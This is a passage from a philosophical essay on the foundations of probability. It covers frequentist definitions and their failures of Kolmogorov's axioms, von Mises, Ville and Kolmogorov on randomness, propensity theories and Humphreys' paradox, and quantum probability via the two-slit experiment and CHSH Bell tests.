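The larger worry is whether a real coin has a limiting frequency at all. *On Individual Risk* (2014) notes that we can only assume the limit exists, though frequencies in real trials give the assumption some support. Hájek objects in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that an endless series of trials would be radically unlike the actual world and might even break laws of nature. Vervoort answers that physics is full of such idealizations. Textbooks define the electric field at a point by the force that would act on a tiny charge there, whether or not one is present.

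The laws of electromagnetism determine the force that would act on the charge, but if a coin toss is a chance process, nothing determines which endless sequence the coin would produce. A fair coin could land heads forever, and the law of large numbers implies only that this has probability 0. A frequentist can say that the relative frequency of heads would *almost certainly* converge to 1/2, but "almost certainly" means "with probability 1", so the definition of probability would be circular.

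The limiting frequency also depends on the order of the trials. In *Fifteen Arguments Against Hypothetical Frequentism*, Hájek imagines a coin tossed on a train that shuttles between west and east. In order of time, the results repeat the pattern heads, heads, tails, so the limit for heads is 2/3. In order from west to east, the same results alternate between heads and tails, so the limit is 1/2. Vervoort replies that only the order in time counts, because probabilities concern real series of experiments. This settles the case of one coin, but for atoms that decay side by side he also allows results drawn at random from the series, and the definition was supposed to explain what "at random" means.

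### An endless list of results

Suppose that trial 1 gives the result 1, trial 2 gives 2, and so on. Each number occurs only once, so its frequency after n trials is at most 1/n, which tends to 0. Every trial gives some number, so the event "some number occurs" always has frequency 1. Countable additivity fails because it would require infinitely many zeros to add up to 1. Finite sets have limiting frequency 0 and cofinite sets have limiting frequency 1, which are their probabilities in the earlier example where only Axiom VI failed.

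Von Mises's second condition excludes this sequence, which is completely predictable, but it doesn't remove the problem. Suppose that on trial n someone draws a ticket from an urn that holds tickets 1 to n. From trial 7 on, ticket 7 has probability 1/n of being drawn, and its frequency almost certainly tends to 0. A place selection can only skip ahead to later trials, where ticket 7 is even less likely. Even numbers come up about half the time whichever trials a rule selects. So the sequence meets the condition for each single number and for the even numbers, but its limits still violate Axiom VI.

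A frequentist can reasonably object that the urn changes from one trial to the next, so the trials don't repeat the same experiment. But the axiom still doesn't follow from the definition. The frequentist must either require it of collectives as an extra condition or assume that no repeatable experiment behaves like the urn. In practice the assumption is harmless, because an instrument distinguishes only finitely many results and the problem cannot arise with a finite list.

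### Two lamps

Closure of the event space is a more serious difficulty, because it fails with only two events. Consider a device with a red lamp and a green lamp:

1. Divide the trials into blocks, so that block k runs from trial 2ᵏ up to the one before trial 2ᵏ⁺¹. The blocks are 1, then 2 to 3, then 4 to 7, then 8 to 15, and so on.
2. The red lamp lights on every even-numbered trial. Call this event A.
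3. The green lamp lights on even-numbered trials in the blocks where k is even, and on odd-numbered trials in the other blocks. Call this event B.

Each lamp lights on every second trial within a block, apart from the very first, so both frequencies tend to 1/2. Both lamps light together on the even-numbered trials of the blocks where k is even, and never in the other blocks. The frequency of "A and B" therefore rises during one block and falls during the next:

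| Trials so far | Both lamps lit | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 127 | 42 | 0.331 |
| 255 | 42 | 0.165 |
| 511 | 170 | 0.333 |
| 1,023 | 170 | 0.166 |
| 2,047 | 682 | 0.333 |
| 4,095 | 682 | 0.167 |

Each block is about as long as all the earlier ones together, so the relative frequency of "A and B" keeps swinging between roughly 1/3 and 1/6 and has no limit. "A or B" has no limiting frequency either. The events with limiting frequencies therefore do not form a field, and Axiom I fails, as it did for limiting densities of whole numbers.

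Requiring each lamp's sequence to be random doesn't help either. Suppose a fair coin decides on each trial whether the red lamp lights, and the green lamp copies the red one in the blocks where k is even and does the opposite in the others. Each lamp alone then behaves like a fair coin, and no rule based only on that lamp's record will find a favourable subsequence. The frequency with which both light still swings between about 1/3 and 1/6. Von Mises allowed for such cases by calling two collectives combinable only if their joint results also form a collective.

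A joint frequency can also be missing simply because the two events were never observed together. Suppose a camera can photograph only one of the lamps on each trial, and half of the photographs of each lamp show it lit. The photographs don't give a frequency for both lamps being lit, and any value from 0 to 1/2 would fit them. One can answer that the lamps were lit together some definite number of times, whether or not anyone recorded it. That answer is disputed for events in quantum physics that nobody can measure together.

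### Ville's objection

In 1939 the French mathematician Jean Ville raised another objection to collectives. For any countable set of place selections, he constructed a sequence of heads and tails in which the frequency of heads tends to 1/2, both overall and in every infinite subsequence they select, yet after every toss at least half of the results so far are heads.

The probability that heads never trail in 10,000 tosses of a fair coin is about 0.8%, and it tends to 0 as the number of tosses grows. In an endless series of fair tosses, heads fall behind at some point with probability 1. Ville's sequence is therefore a collective that breaks a law of probability theory.

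A gambler can also exploit it. Suppose that the lead of heads over tails kept returning to some number m without ever again falling below it. The toss after each return would then have to be heads, so the rule "select every toss that follows a lead of exactly m" would eventually select only heads. If the set contains this rule for every m, that cannot happen, and the lead must grow without bound. A gambler who bets one franc on heads at every toss therefore never has a net loss and eventually wins any given sum. The profit per toss tends to 0, so the place selections, which test only frequencies, do not detect it.

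Ville's remedy was to test a sequence with betting strategies that can also vary the stake, which he called martingales. Vervoort doesn't consider the objection a real problem and cites Ville's own favourable verdict on von Mises. A frequentist can hold that probability requires only the limit, however the frequencies approach it, but must then accept that collectives don't yield all of Kolmogorov's theory, which includes theorems about how frequencies approach the limit.

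### Kolmogorov's return to frequencies

According to Shafer and Vovk, Kolmogorov complained in 1963 that his axioms had been so successful mathematically that many mathematicians no longer cared how probability theory applies to the world. That year, in a paper on tables of random numbers, he returned to von Mises's idea. He still thought that limits in infinite sequences were irrelevant to practice, where every series is finite. But he had changed his mind since his 1939 letter to Fréchet and now thought mathematics could describe the randomness of finite series exactly.

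Kolmogorov's definition replaces "every rule" with a finite set of rules, and the limit with a margin of error. A table of zeros and ones is random for a given set of selection rules if, whenever one of the rules selects at least n entries, the frequency of ones among them is within ε of a fixed number p. Kolmogorov proved that such tables exist for every p as long as there are not too many rules. With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, there can be up to about 33 million rules.

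In 1965 Kolmogorov proposed a different measure, the complexity of a sequence, which is the length in binary digits of the shortest computer program that prints it. A thousand heads in a row have a very short program. Most sequences don't, because there are far fewer short programs than sequences. Fewer than one in a thousand sequences of any given length have a program more than ten digits shorter than the sequence itself. Kolmogorov treated a sequence as random if no program much shorter than the sequence prints it.

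Stable frequencies then follow from counting. There are about 2⁹⁶⁶ sequences of 1,000 tosses with exactly 600 heads. If they are numbered, 966 binary digits are enough to identify any one of them, and ten more state that the number of heads is 600. That makes 976 digits instead of 1,000, plus a fixed set of instructions. In longer series with 60% heads, the saving grows and soon outweighs the instructions. So a long sequence that no program can shorten must have close to half heads. Per Martin-Löf, a Swedish logician who worked with Kolmogorov in Moscow, extended the idea to endless sequences in 1966. He defined a sequence as random if it passes every statistical test that a computer could carry out. Ville's one-sided sequences fail at least one of these tests.

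Short descriptions also matter for Cournot's principle, which *Algorithmic Information Theory and Foundations of Probability* (2009) applies to events that can be described briefly, such as getting more than 600,000 or fewer than 400,000 tails in a million tosses. This event would be very unlikely with a fair coin, so if it happens we reject the hypothesis that the coin is fair.

The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, though only by at most a fixed amount, and no program can find the shortest program for every sequence. We can discover that a record is not random by finding a short description of it, but we can't in general prove that no short description exists. Vervoort thinks that the complexity of strings has little to do with physical randomness, because a program can generate the strings that mathematicians discuss. This seems to overlook that the finite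 definition applies to any written record, including a list of coin tosses.

### Do the axioms become theorems?

Vervoort wants to revive von Mises's frequency theory without collectives. On his definition, an event has a probability only if one can repeat an experiment under the same conditions and the frequencies of all its results settle to within a precision δ. The event's probability is then its frequency in a series long enough for the frequencies to settle. He drops the randomness condition, citing a proof by Donald Gillies that Kolmogorov's axioms follow from stable frequencies without it. Vervoort writes that the axioms "become theorems" in such theories, whereas most other interpretations do not explain why probabilities obey them.

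For a single experiment with a finite list of results, he is right. If every result on the list has a limiting frequency, so does every set of results, because its frequency is a finite sum. The event space is then closed, additivity holds, and Axiom VI excludes nothing. This is an advantage over accounts that must postulate the addition rule.

The claim fails when there are infinitely many possible results. If the trials give 1, 2, 3 and so on, no number's frequency exceeds 0.001 after the first thousand trials. To that precision, each number's frequency has settled at 0, while the frequency of getting some number stays at 1. Vervoort could use the actual frequencies in a run of, say, 5,000 trials, which do add up to 1, but then each number's probability depends on when the trials stop. He extends his definition to continuous quantities such as the velocity of a molecule, where mathematicians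 rely on countable additivity, but the axiom remains an assumption there.

The lamps raise a problem for a different part of the claim. An experiment that records only the red lamp has a stable frequency, and so does one that records only the green lamp. The experiment that records both has none, so it has no probabilities on Vervoort's definition. His account is consistent because it ties each probability to an experiment, but it yields the axioms only within a single experiment. The definition does not guarantee that two events with probabilities also have a joint probability.

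He can reply that the device changes its behaviour from block to block, so its conditions are not constant. He treats unstable frequencies this way in general. If a series that ought to be stable isn't, physicists look for a hidden cause. He does admit that frequencies often fail to settle. Oil droplets that bounce across a vibrating film follow stable statistics only when the experimenters tune the vibration, droplet size and viscosity precisely, and the number of patients in a hospital ward may have no stable statistics at all. But "the same conditions" may come to mean "whatever conditions give stable frequencies", which is close to how he defines them. It would then be true by definition that the same conditions give the same probabilities. Experience supports the narrower claim that, with dice, coins and atoms, when two results each have stable frequencies and can be recorded together,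 their joint frequency is stable too. This is good evidence for Axiom I in those cases, but it does not prove the axiom.

Corella (2020), in *A Possible-Worlds Semantics for Kolmogorov's Axiomatization of Probability Theory*, finds it puzzling that Kolmogorov needed frequencies to interpret the axioms, since the closeness of frequencies to probabilities follows from those axioms by the law of large numbers. He instead treats outcomes as possible worlds and probabilities as numbers assigned to sets of them. This avoids the problems with sequences, but it leaves open what the numbers measure, and the attraction of frequencies was that they made this clear.

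Vervoort's view also leaves open why frequencies settle down at all. He thinks something in nature must stabilize them, and he regards the question of what it is as one of the most intriguing in science.

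## Propensity: chance as a causal tendency

If something in nature stabilizes frequencies, the experiment itself is the obvious candidate. In the late 1950s Popper proposed that an experimental set-up has a tendency, of a certain strength, to produce each of its possible results. He called this tendency a propensity, and he got the idea from quantum events such as the decay of a single atom. A propensity resembles the fragility of a glass, which the glass has even if it never breaks. The comparison is imperfect because a fragile glass breaks whenever it hits a stone floor, while a fair coin lands heads only some of the time. On this view, a coin tossed once and then melted down could have had a propensity of 1/2 to land heads, whatever the result.

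Like chance in Lewis's account, a propensity belongs to the whole experiment. Neither pennies nor photons have propensities by themselves, according to *Remarks on the use of objective probabilities in Bell-CHSH inequalities* (2022). For example, if a machine always throws a fair coin with the same carefully chosen force, the chance of heads may be far from 1/2.

Philosophers disagree about what a propensity is a tendency to produce. In Donald Gillies's long-run version, a set of repeatable conditions has a propensity to produce, over many repetitions, frequencies close to the probabilities. Popper's early papers also tied propensities to frequencies, but he later adopted a single-case version, in which each toss of a coin has its own propensity to land heads. Ronald Giere, David Miller and James Fetzer also defended single-case versions. Gillies thinks that a probability for a single event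 can only be a degree of belief.

Gillies prefers the long-run version because experiments can test it. A propensity of 1/2 on each toss is compatible with every possible sequence of heads and tails, so he considers single-case propensities metaphysical. This advantage looks smaller than he suggests. Any frequency of heads is also possible under a long-run propensity of 1/2, so testing that hypothesis requires a rule for rejecting hypotheses that make the observed frequency very improbable. Gillies has such a rule, but someone who believes in single-case propensities can also apply it to a series of similar tosses.

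The long-run version also shares some problems with frequentism. A man's probability of dying of a heart attack at 40 depends on whether we place him in a sequence of men, smokers or Europeans. Gillies can answer that the generating conditions determine the sequence. Suárez, in *A Critique of Empiricist Propensity Theories*, asks why the theory still needs a sequence if the physical conditions already fix the probability. Vervoort, by contrast, thinks that Popper's definition still relies on frequencies, so it's hard to see what the propensity adds, and that belonging to a single atom doesn't make a probability more objective.

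### Whether tendencies add up

Frequencies add because they come from counting, but nothing similar makes dispositions in general add, even when they come in degrees. Miller, following Popper, suggests that propensities are like generalized forces, and the strengths of forces don't simply add. For example, pulls of 3 and 4 newtons at right angles combine into a pull of 5 newtons.

A scale from 0 to 1 doesn't guarantee additivity either. Suppose we measure the propensities of a fair die by the squares of the usual probabilities. A certain event still has 1, an impossible event still has 0, and the order of events by strength is unchanged. But "one" and "two" now have 1/36 each, while "one or two" has 1/9, twice their sum. A propensity theorist can choose a scale on which the numbers add only if the tendencies themselves allow one, and calling them dispositions doesn't show that they do.

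Kolmogorov's argument from frequencies supports the long-run version. The frequencies that a set-up tends to produce are additive, so its propensities must be too, at least approximately. But the two lamps and the endless list of results from the previous section are problems here too. *Analysis of classical and quantum mechanical concepts of probability* (2024) concludes that propensity theories tied to frequencies fail to satisfy the full calculus for the same reasons that frequency theories do.

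The argument from frequencies is circular for a single toss, because only the law of large numbers connects each toss's propensity to a frequency, and that law already assumes the addition rule. Miller therefore regards it as a factual question whether propensities obey the probability calculus.

### Photons and a half-silvered mirror

In 1985 the philosopher Paul Humphreys argued that single-case propensities cannot be probabilities, because they break the rules for conditional probability. In his example, a source emits a photon towards a half-silvered mirror, which lets some photons through and reflects others. Humphreys used letters for the propensities, but numbers make the conflict easier to see. At the moment of emission:

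1. The photon has a propensity of 0.8 to reach the mirror.
2. Given that it reaches the mirror, it has a propensity of 0.5 to pass through.
3. Given that it misses the mirror, it has a propensity of 0 to pass through.
4. Whether it later passes through makes no difference to its propensity to reach the mirror, which is 0.8 given that it passes and 0.8 given that it doesn't.

By the multiplication rule, the propensity to reach the mirror and pass through is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. We can also calculate it in the other order. By the theorem on total probability, the propensity to pass through is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.4. Multiplying this by the propensity to reach the mirror given that the photon passes through, which is 0.8, gives 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, so the same event has two different propensities.

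Bayes' theorem leads to the same conflict. It makes the propensity to reach the mirror, given that the photon passes through, 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.4 = 1, but the fourth assumption makes it 0.8. For photons that don't pass through, the ratio formula gives 0.4 / 0.6 = 2/3 instead of 0.8. Other numbers lead to the same conflict as long as the photon might miss the mirror and might pass through it. The argument is known as "Humphreys' paradox", but *Potentiality realism* (2023) agrees with the physicist Leslie Ballentine that it is a theorem, since the conclusion follows from the assumptions.

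A photon can't pass through a mirror that it never reached, so we can be certain that a photon which passed through had reached the mirror. But this certainty is a credence, and the fourth assumption concerns what the set-up tends to do, so it doesn't follow that the answer is 1. Wesley Salmon illustrated the difference with a corpse. Given suitable data, we can calculate the probability that a bullet through the head caused the death, but it would be strange to say that the corpse has a propensity of that size to have had its skull perforated.

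### Is the photon's arrival independent of its passage?

The philosopher McCurdy rejected the fourth assumption in 1996. He argued that the initial arrangement of the apparatus makes the value 1, because if the system produces a photon that passes through the mirror, it must also produce one that reaches it. He added that the same apparatus influences both events, so they can be statistically dependent even though the later one has no effect on the earlier one. Suárez makes the same general point about probabilities. A falling barometer doesn't cause a storm, but storms are more frequent after it falls because low pressure causes both.

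In *Some Considerations on Conditional Chances* (2004), Humphreys replied with the example of a radioactive source inside a spherical detector that misses some of the emitted alpha particles. Nothing before the emission determines whether the atom will decay, so he saw no common causal factor that could link the emission to the later detection. He concluded that the propensity for emission is the same whether or not the detector registers the particle.

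This reply succeeds against McCurdy's appeal to common causes, but his reading of conditional propensity doesn't depend on that appeal. Miller had proposed the same reading in 1994, and Humphreys calls it "co-production". On this reading, the propensity to reach the mirror given passage is the world's initial tendency to develop into one where the photon reaches the mirror, supposing that it develops into one where the photon passes. This equals the propensity to produce both events divided by the propensity to produce passage, which for the photon is 0.4 / 0.4 = 1. It is also 1 for the alpha particle, since the detector has no other source of radiation and registers nothing without an emission.

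Humphreys' other objection to co-production is better. Co-production treats a conditional propensity as a ratio of two unconditional ones, so the condition has no physical effect on the tendency. In his words, there are then "conditional probabilities but only absolute propensities". On this account, the propensity to catch flu given exposure to a sick person does not measure what exposure does to the body.

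*Conditional probabilities and Humphreys' Paradox* traces the conflict to an ambiguity in the word "given", which can describe the set-up that produces an event or introduce a supposition about the outcome of a fixed set-up. If someone replaces the half-silvered mirror with an opaque one, no photon passes through, but the propensity to reach the mirror stays at 0.8. This supports the fourth assumption when "given" describes the set-up. If the set-up stays the same and we consider only the cases where the photon passes, the proportion in which it reached the mirror is 1. Both statements are true, and they conflict only if we write them in the same notation and apply Bayes' theorem to them together.

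This seems to me the most convincing diagnosis of the contradiction, but it concedes part of Humphreys's point, that conditional probability in Kolmogorov's sense does not measure how strongly one event tends to bring about another.

### Other values for the backward propensity

Humphreys' 2004 survey distinguishes three more readings of conditional propensity, and each gives a different value for the photon.

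| Reading | Propensity to reach the mirror, given that the photon passes | Given that it doesn't pass |
|---|---|---|
| Co-production, same as the ratio formula | 1 | 2/3 |
| Temporal evolution: the tendency changes only as events happen, so later events come too late to affect it | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Renormalization: the chance as it stands once the condition has occurred | 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Causal influence: how strongly the condition promotes the event | 0 | 0 |

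Only the co-production reading agrees with the ratio formula in both columns. Humphreys claimed that a version of the paradox arises for all four readings, but for co-production his claim depends on the alpha particles. Under renormalization, he located the conflict in the case where the photon passes. The conflict is clearer when the photon doesn't pass, because it then either reached the mirror or missed it, and neither possibility gives 2/3.

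Milne (1986), in *Can There Be a Realist Single-Case Interpretation of Probability?*, used renormalization to show that the problem isn't limited to past events. The probability that a fair die shows 6, given that it shows an even number, is 1/3. But the die can show an even number only by showing 2, 4 or 6, so once it has done so, the result is already settled. When two coins land one after the other, the first can leave the second open, but it has already landed by the time the second does. The probability that the first landed heads, given that the second did, therefore can't be a single-case propensity. Milne concluded that we should give up single-case chances.

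Miller answers that "given" doesn't mean the condition has already happened. Before the roll, we suppose that the die will show an even number, which leaves open whether it will show 6. The propensity of a 6 is then (1/6) / (1/2) = 1/3. This keeps the usual probabilities for the die, but with the same drawback as for the photon.

Milne also assumed, as Lewis did, that past events are no longer matters of chance. *The arrow of chance* challenges this with a case of backwards causation, in which a later event causes an earlier one. The paper concludes that an event's chance depends on its causal history rather than on time itself, so some past events could still be chancy. But this wouldn't help with the die or the coins unless they involved backwards causation.

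### Are backward propensities meaningless?

Perhaps there is no propensity to have reached the mirror given later passage, in which case the fourth assumption would be neither true nor false. Humphreys replied that we can sensibly discuss whether someone with flu has a propensity to have been exposed earlier, even if the answer is that no such propensity exists. Even if there is no backward propensity, that doesn't let us identify propensities with probabilities. Passage has probability 0.4, so the ratio formula assigns a number to the backward case whether or not it corresponds to a propensity.

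Forbidding propensities that point backwards in time may not be enough, since Suárez gives an example without a clear order in time. He estimates that his probability of flying to North America is 0.9 if it is spring and 0.4 overall. Spring has probability 1/4, so by Bayes' theorem the probability that it is spring, given that he flies, is 0.9 × 0.25 / 0.4, or about 0.56. Spring may give him a propensity to travel, but his travelling does not give the season a propensity to be spring. Since the flight happens during the spring, this asymmetry must come from causation.

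### Long-run propensities

Gillies can accept the backward value because he reads it as a statement about repetitions. In his example, one machine makes 800 frisbees a day, of which 1% are defective, and another makes 200 a day, of which 2% are defective, so the first produces 8 of the 12 defective frisbees. If someone picks one frisbee at random every day, then among the days when it is defective, the set-up tends to produce a frequency of about 2/3 for frisbees from the first machine.

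The photons pose no difficulty on this reading. Of 1,000 photons, about 800 reach the mirror and 400 pass through, and every photon that passes through has reached the mirror. The fourth assumption is therefore false for these frequencies, as we would expect detectors to confirm. Milne agrees that conditional probabilities pose no problem for long-run propensities.

Humphreys objects that Gillies's solution brings back the dependence on a reference class that propensities were supposed to remove. It also changes the subject, since Humphreys's argument was about the tendency of a single photon. Someone who never believed in such tendencies can accept the solution without loss, but someone who turned to propensities because a single atom seemed to have a chance of decaying within the hour still has to deal with the argument.

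### Which of Kolmogorov's rules is at risk

Even if Humphreys is right, all six axioms can survive. At the moment of emission, the photon has four possible histories, with these propensities:

| | Passes through | Doesn't pass through |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the mirror | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Misses the mirror | 0 | 0.2 |

These numbers form a discrete measure, so the propensity to reach the mirror is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. Humphreys' fourth assumption concerns only conditional propensities, and conditional probability doesn't appear in the axioms. If the argument is sound, the ratio formula misdescribes causal tendencies, but unconditional chances at a fixed time may still obey the axioms.

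Milne objected to this outcome because he thought a theory that ignores conditional probabilities would interpret measures with a total of 1 but not the probability calculus. Humphreys drew a broader conclusion and denied that standard probability theory is "a universal theory of chance phenomena". This is fair if he means that the theory leaves out the direction of causation, but it doesn't follow that the chances of the photon's four histories need different mathematics.

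### New axioms for propensities

Some authors have nevertheless written new calculi for propensities. *Potentiality realism* names Fetzer and Donald Nute, Nicolas Gisin, and Ballentine, and quotes Gillies's comparison of such systems with non-Euclidean geometry. The comparison is slightly misleading, because measurements of space can favour one geometry over another, whereas the frequencies in the photon experiment fit Kolmogorov's theory perfectly. The calculi differ from that theory in how they describe causes.

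Lyon considered a more conservative repair, which uses Rényi's axioms but excludes backward propensities. For the photon, we leave "it passes through" off Rényi's list of admissible conditions. The propensity to reach the mirror given passage is then undefined, so we can't do the calculation that led to 0.32. The forward calculation still gives 0.4. We can deal with Milne's die similarly by leaving "even" off the list.

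Lyon's more general problem remains, however. *A note on probability and Hilbert's VI problem* (2015) describes his extension of the paradox as a case where Rényi's axioms also force us to assign values that should stay undefined. A second mirror behind the first shows how this can happen:

1. Suppose that a photon which passes the first mirror has a propensity of 0.5 to pass the second.
2. To state this, we must put "it passes the first mirror" on the list of conditions.
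3. In Rényi's system, every event has a probability given any condition on the list. This includes the earlier event that the photon reached the first mirror.
4. The axioms make that probability 1, so the backward value has returned.

We can't avoid this by removing passage through the first mirror from the list of conditions, because it is a valid condition for what happens next. Rényi's axioms admit or exclude a condition for all events at once, but a cause affects only some of them.

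The 2015 note proposes a more flexible formulation, "probability environments", which places no requirement on the backward values, so they can stay undefined. This avoids the contradiction, but we still have to decide which pairs of events have propensities. If we choose the pairs in which the first event helps to cause the second, the calculus records causal judgments we have already made.

### Suárez's indexed chances

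Suárez instead keeps Kolmogorov's theory and denies that propensities are probabilities, an idea he traces in *Propensities and pragmatism* (2013) to the American philosopher Charles Peirce. In *The Chances of Propensities* (2017), he separates propensities, chances and frequencies, which others often merge. A propensity is a property of a physical set-up, such as the fairness of a coin, and it explains the chances of the possible results. These chances are probabilities, and experimenters test claims about them against observed frequencies.

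He writes a chance as Pₐ(b), where b is a possible result and the index a is the propensity. A fair coin and a bent coin have different propensities, so they give heads different chances. Since the index is not an event, it has no probability under the function it labels. Bayes' theorem therefore can't convert Pₐ(b) into a probability of a given b.

Suárez illustrates this with a coin toss in which someone will release radioactive material if the coin lands heads. The coin's fairness gives heads a chance of 1/2. Landing heads gives the material a chance of decaying in the environment within the next hour, but it doesn't produce a chance that the coin is fair.

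In the photon example, emission gives the photon a 0.8 chance of reaching the mirror. Emission and arrival at the mirror together give it a 0.5 chance of passing through, while emission and a miss give it a chance of 0. Suárez drops the fourth assumption. He accepts that the probability of having reached the mirror, given passage, is 1, but sees no reason to expect it to measure a propensity. Salmon's corpse example likewise poses no problem, because a probability that the bullet caused the death need not correspond to any tendency in the corpse.

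He chose an index after rejecting two other ways to connect propensities with chances. Conditional probability leads back to Humphreys' paradox. An ordinary "if… then" statement counts as true in elementary logic whenever its first part is false, so "if this coin is fair, heads has chance 0.9" would be true of every coin that isn't fair.

The indexed account removes the contradiction partly by making fewer claims. The three chances for the photon don't by themselves imply that, at emission, its chance of passing through is 0.4. We also need the rule that an event's chance now is the average of the chances it may have later, weighted by their probabilities. The theorem on total probability provides this rule if a single probability measure covers both arrival and passage, but we have to assume the rule when the chances have different indexes.

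Suárez also has no argument that chances must add. He says that a toss's chance of 1/2 consists in the coin's being fair, just as a war consists in what the people fighting it do. This may explain why the toss has that chance, but not why the chances of "one" and "two" on a die add up to the chance of "one or two". He assumes from the start that probability functions represent chances. A die's propensity could just as well show itself in the squared numbers, unless something else, such as the frequencies that experimenters observe or the bets that a chance makes reasonable, rules them out.

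## Quantum probabilities: measurements that cannot share one event space

Popper got the idea of propensities from quantum physics, which is also where scientists have most often said that the laws of probability fail. The dispute is about experiments whose results seem to belong to a single set of outcomes but cannot be combined in one.

### Two slits

A source fires electrons one at a time at a wall with two narrow slits, and a screen behind the wall records where each one lands. With both slits open, the screen shows bright and dark stripes, and almost no electrons land on the dark ones. Opening a second slit can therefore keep electrons away from a place they would otherwise reach. Suppose an electron reaches a certain spot on a dark stripe with probability 0.01 when only slit 1 is open, and with the same probability when only slit 2 is open. With both open, it seems that an electron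 reaching that spot must have come through one slit or the other. These events exclude each other, so Axiom V appears to give a probability of 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, although almost no electrons arrive there.

Quantum theory predicts the stripes by giving each path an amplitude, a number that can be negative or complex, and adding the amplitudes before squaring. In the example, each path has an amplitude of size 0.1. Where the amplitudes have the same sign, the probability is (0.1 + 0.1)² = 0.04, and where they have opposite signs it is 0.

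In a 1951 paper, the physicist Richard Feynman kept the ordinary meaning of probability, the expected share of repeated trials. But he wrote of quantum mechanics, "What is changed, and changed radically, is the method of calculating probabilities." As Fuchs and Schack report in *Quantum-Bayesian Coherence* (2013), he later added that unless some apparatus checks the slits, one may not say that an electron goes through one slit or the other.

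The mathematician Bernard Koopman replied in 1957 that such claims come from "a confused view of the laws of probability". The three probabilities belong to three different experiments: slit 1 open, slit 2 open, and both open. Szabó (1996), in *Is there anything non-classical?*, points out that the union of the events "slit 1 alone is open and the electron arrives" and "slit 2 alone is open and the electron arrives" is not the event "both slits are open and the electron arrives". Axiom V therefore does not connect the three probabilities.

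Porta Mana (2020), in *The rule of conditional probability is valid in quantum theory*, reproduces the apparent violation of the theorem on total probability with an urn that holds one blue and one red ball. Under one drawing rule, a blue ball goes back into the urn and a red one is thrown away, so the probability of blue on the second draw is 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1 = 3/4. Under the opposite rule, blue is thrown away and red goes back, so the probability is 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Taking the left side of the theorem from one rule and the right side from the other gives the contradiction 3/4 = 1/4, which comes from mixing the two rules.

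He also describes electron-type experiments with light in which the slit detectors can have any efficiency from useless to perfect. The stripes fade as the detectors improve and vanish when they are perfect. For each efficiency, the theorem on total probability connects the readings at the slits with those at the screen. According to *Quantum Measurement Trees, I* (2025), the probability of reaching a spot on the screen given the slit seems to be undefined when there are no detectors.

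Koopman's reply preserves the axioms, but it doesn't explain why closing slit 2 should matter to an electron that goes through slit 1. Feynman's sum of 0.02 depends on the assumption that it does not. Fuchs and Schack point out that there is little reason to assume this for a single electron, since changing the experiment may simply change the probabilities. The assumption is better justified for two particles far apart, because what someone does to one should not affect the other.

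### Sixteen combinations

In 1964 the physicist John Bell found a conflict between quantum theory and this idea. In 1969 John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt turned that conflict into a practical test, and physicists call their result the CHSH inequality.

A source sends one particle to Anna and another to Ben. Anna's instrument has two settings, and on each trial she uses one of them and gets +1 or −1. Let A be her result with one setting and A′ her result with the other. Ben's results are B and B′. Suppose that on every trial all four results have definite values, including the two that nobody measures, and that neither person's choice affects the other's results. *A game-theoretic probability approach to loopholes in CHSH experiments* (2026) identifies the existence of all four values as the key assumption of the inequality. An outcome is then a combination of four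 signs, and there are sixteen of them. For each one, compute

S = AB + AB′ + A′B − A′B′

| | B = +1, B′ = +1 | B = +1, B′ = −1 | B = −1, B′ = +1 | B = −1, B′ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = +1, A′ = +1 | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| A = +1, A′ = −1 | 2 | −2 | 2 | −2 |
| A = −1, A′ = +1 | −2 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| A = −1, A′ = −1 | −2 | −2 | 2 | 2 |

The sum is always 2 or −2. If B and B′ are equal, the last two terms cancel and the others add up to 2 or −2. If they differ, the first two terms cancel instead.

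For any discrete probability measure on the sixteen combinations, the average of S is a weighted average of 2s and −2s, so it lies between −2 and 2. It also equals the sum of the averages of its four terms, each with its sign. Anna and Ben can estimate the average of AB from the trials in which they measured A and B, as long as their choices of setting are independent of the particles' values.

Quantum theory predicts a larger value for some entangled pairs, in which it describes the two particles jointly but neither one completely by itself. When suitably entangled photons meet polarizing filters, the results agree with probability cos²θ, where θ is the angle between the filters. Suppose Anna sets her filter to 0° or 45° and Ben sets his to 22.5° or −22.5°. For three of the four pairs of settings, the angle is 22.5° and the results agree 85.4% of the time. For A′ and B′ (45° and −22.5°),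 the angle is 67.5° and they agree only 14.6% of the time. The average products are 0.707, 0.707, 0.707 and −0.707, so S is 2√2, or about 2.83, the highest value quantum theory allows.

### Testing the inequality

Early experiments agreed with quantum theory but left loopholes. *Addressing Local Realism through Bell Tests at Colliders* (2025) defines a loophole as a class of models that an experiment fails to exclude, in which values are predetermined and there is no influence at a distance. For instance, if many particles escape detection, the detected ones may be a biased sample. If the two sides are too close together, a signal could carry Anna's setting to Ben's particle in time to affect his result.

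Hensen and colleagues (2015), in *Experimental loophole-free violation of a Bell inequality using entangled electron spins*, dealt with both problems in Delft. In each of two laboratories 1.3 km apart, they held an electron in a defect in a diamond chip. Each electron emitted a photon entangled with it, and the photons met at a station in between, where a particular signal showed that the two electrons had become entangled. Every pair identified this way gave two results, so no lost pairs could bias the sample. Random-number generators selected the settings, and the instruments finished reading the electrons before light could travel between the laboratories, which takes about 4.3 microseconds.

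In 245 trials, S was 2.42 with a standard error of 0.20. A model that obeys the CHSH inequality, even one whose particles' behavior can depend on earlier trials, would produce a result at least this extreme with probability at most 0.039, so the experiment by itself is modest evidence against such models. Later in 2015, teams led by Marissa Giustina and Lynden Shalm closed the same loopholes with photons and highly efficient detectors, and the corresponding probability was below one in a million in both experiments.

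Physicists have since sent entangled photons much farther. *Violation of Bell Inequality with Time-Energy Entangled Photons* (2026) reports a test across 10.2 km of open, turbulent air, in which S exceeded 2 by 4.3 standard deviations. The interference had an average contrast of 78%, and noise that reduces the contrast to this level should reduce S from 2.83 to about 2.2. At a contrast of 71%, the violation would disappear. The result shows that the quantum correlations persist over long distances, but the Delft experiment and its successors are better evidence against predetermined values. *Three ways to find comfort with the Bell proof* (2026) cautions that counting standard deviations assumes we know how the observations are distributed. If the settings are completely random, statisticians can guarantee an upper limit on the probability of a chance violation.

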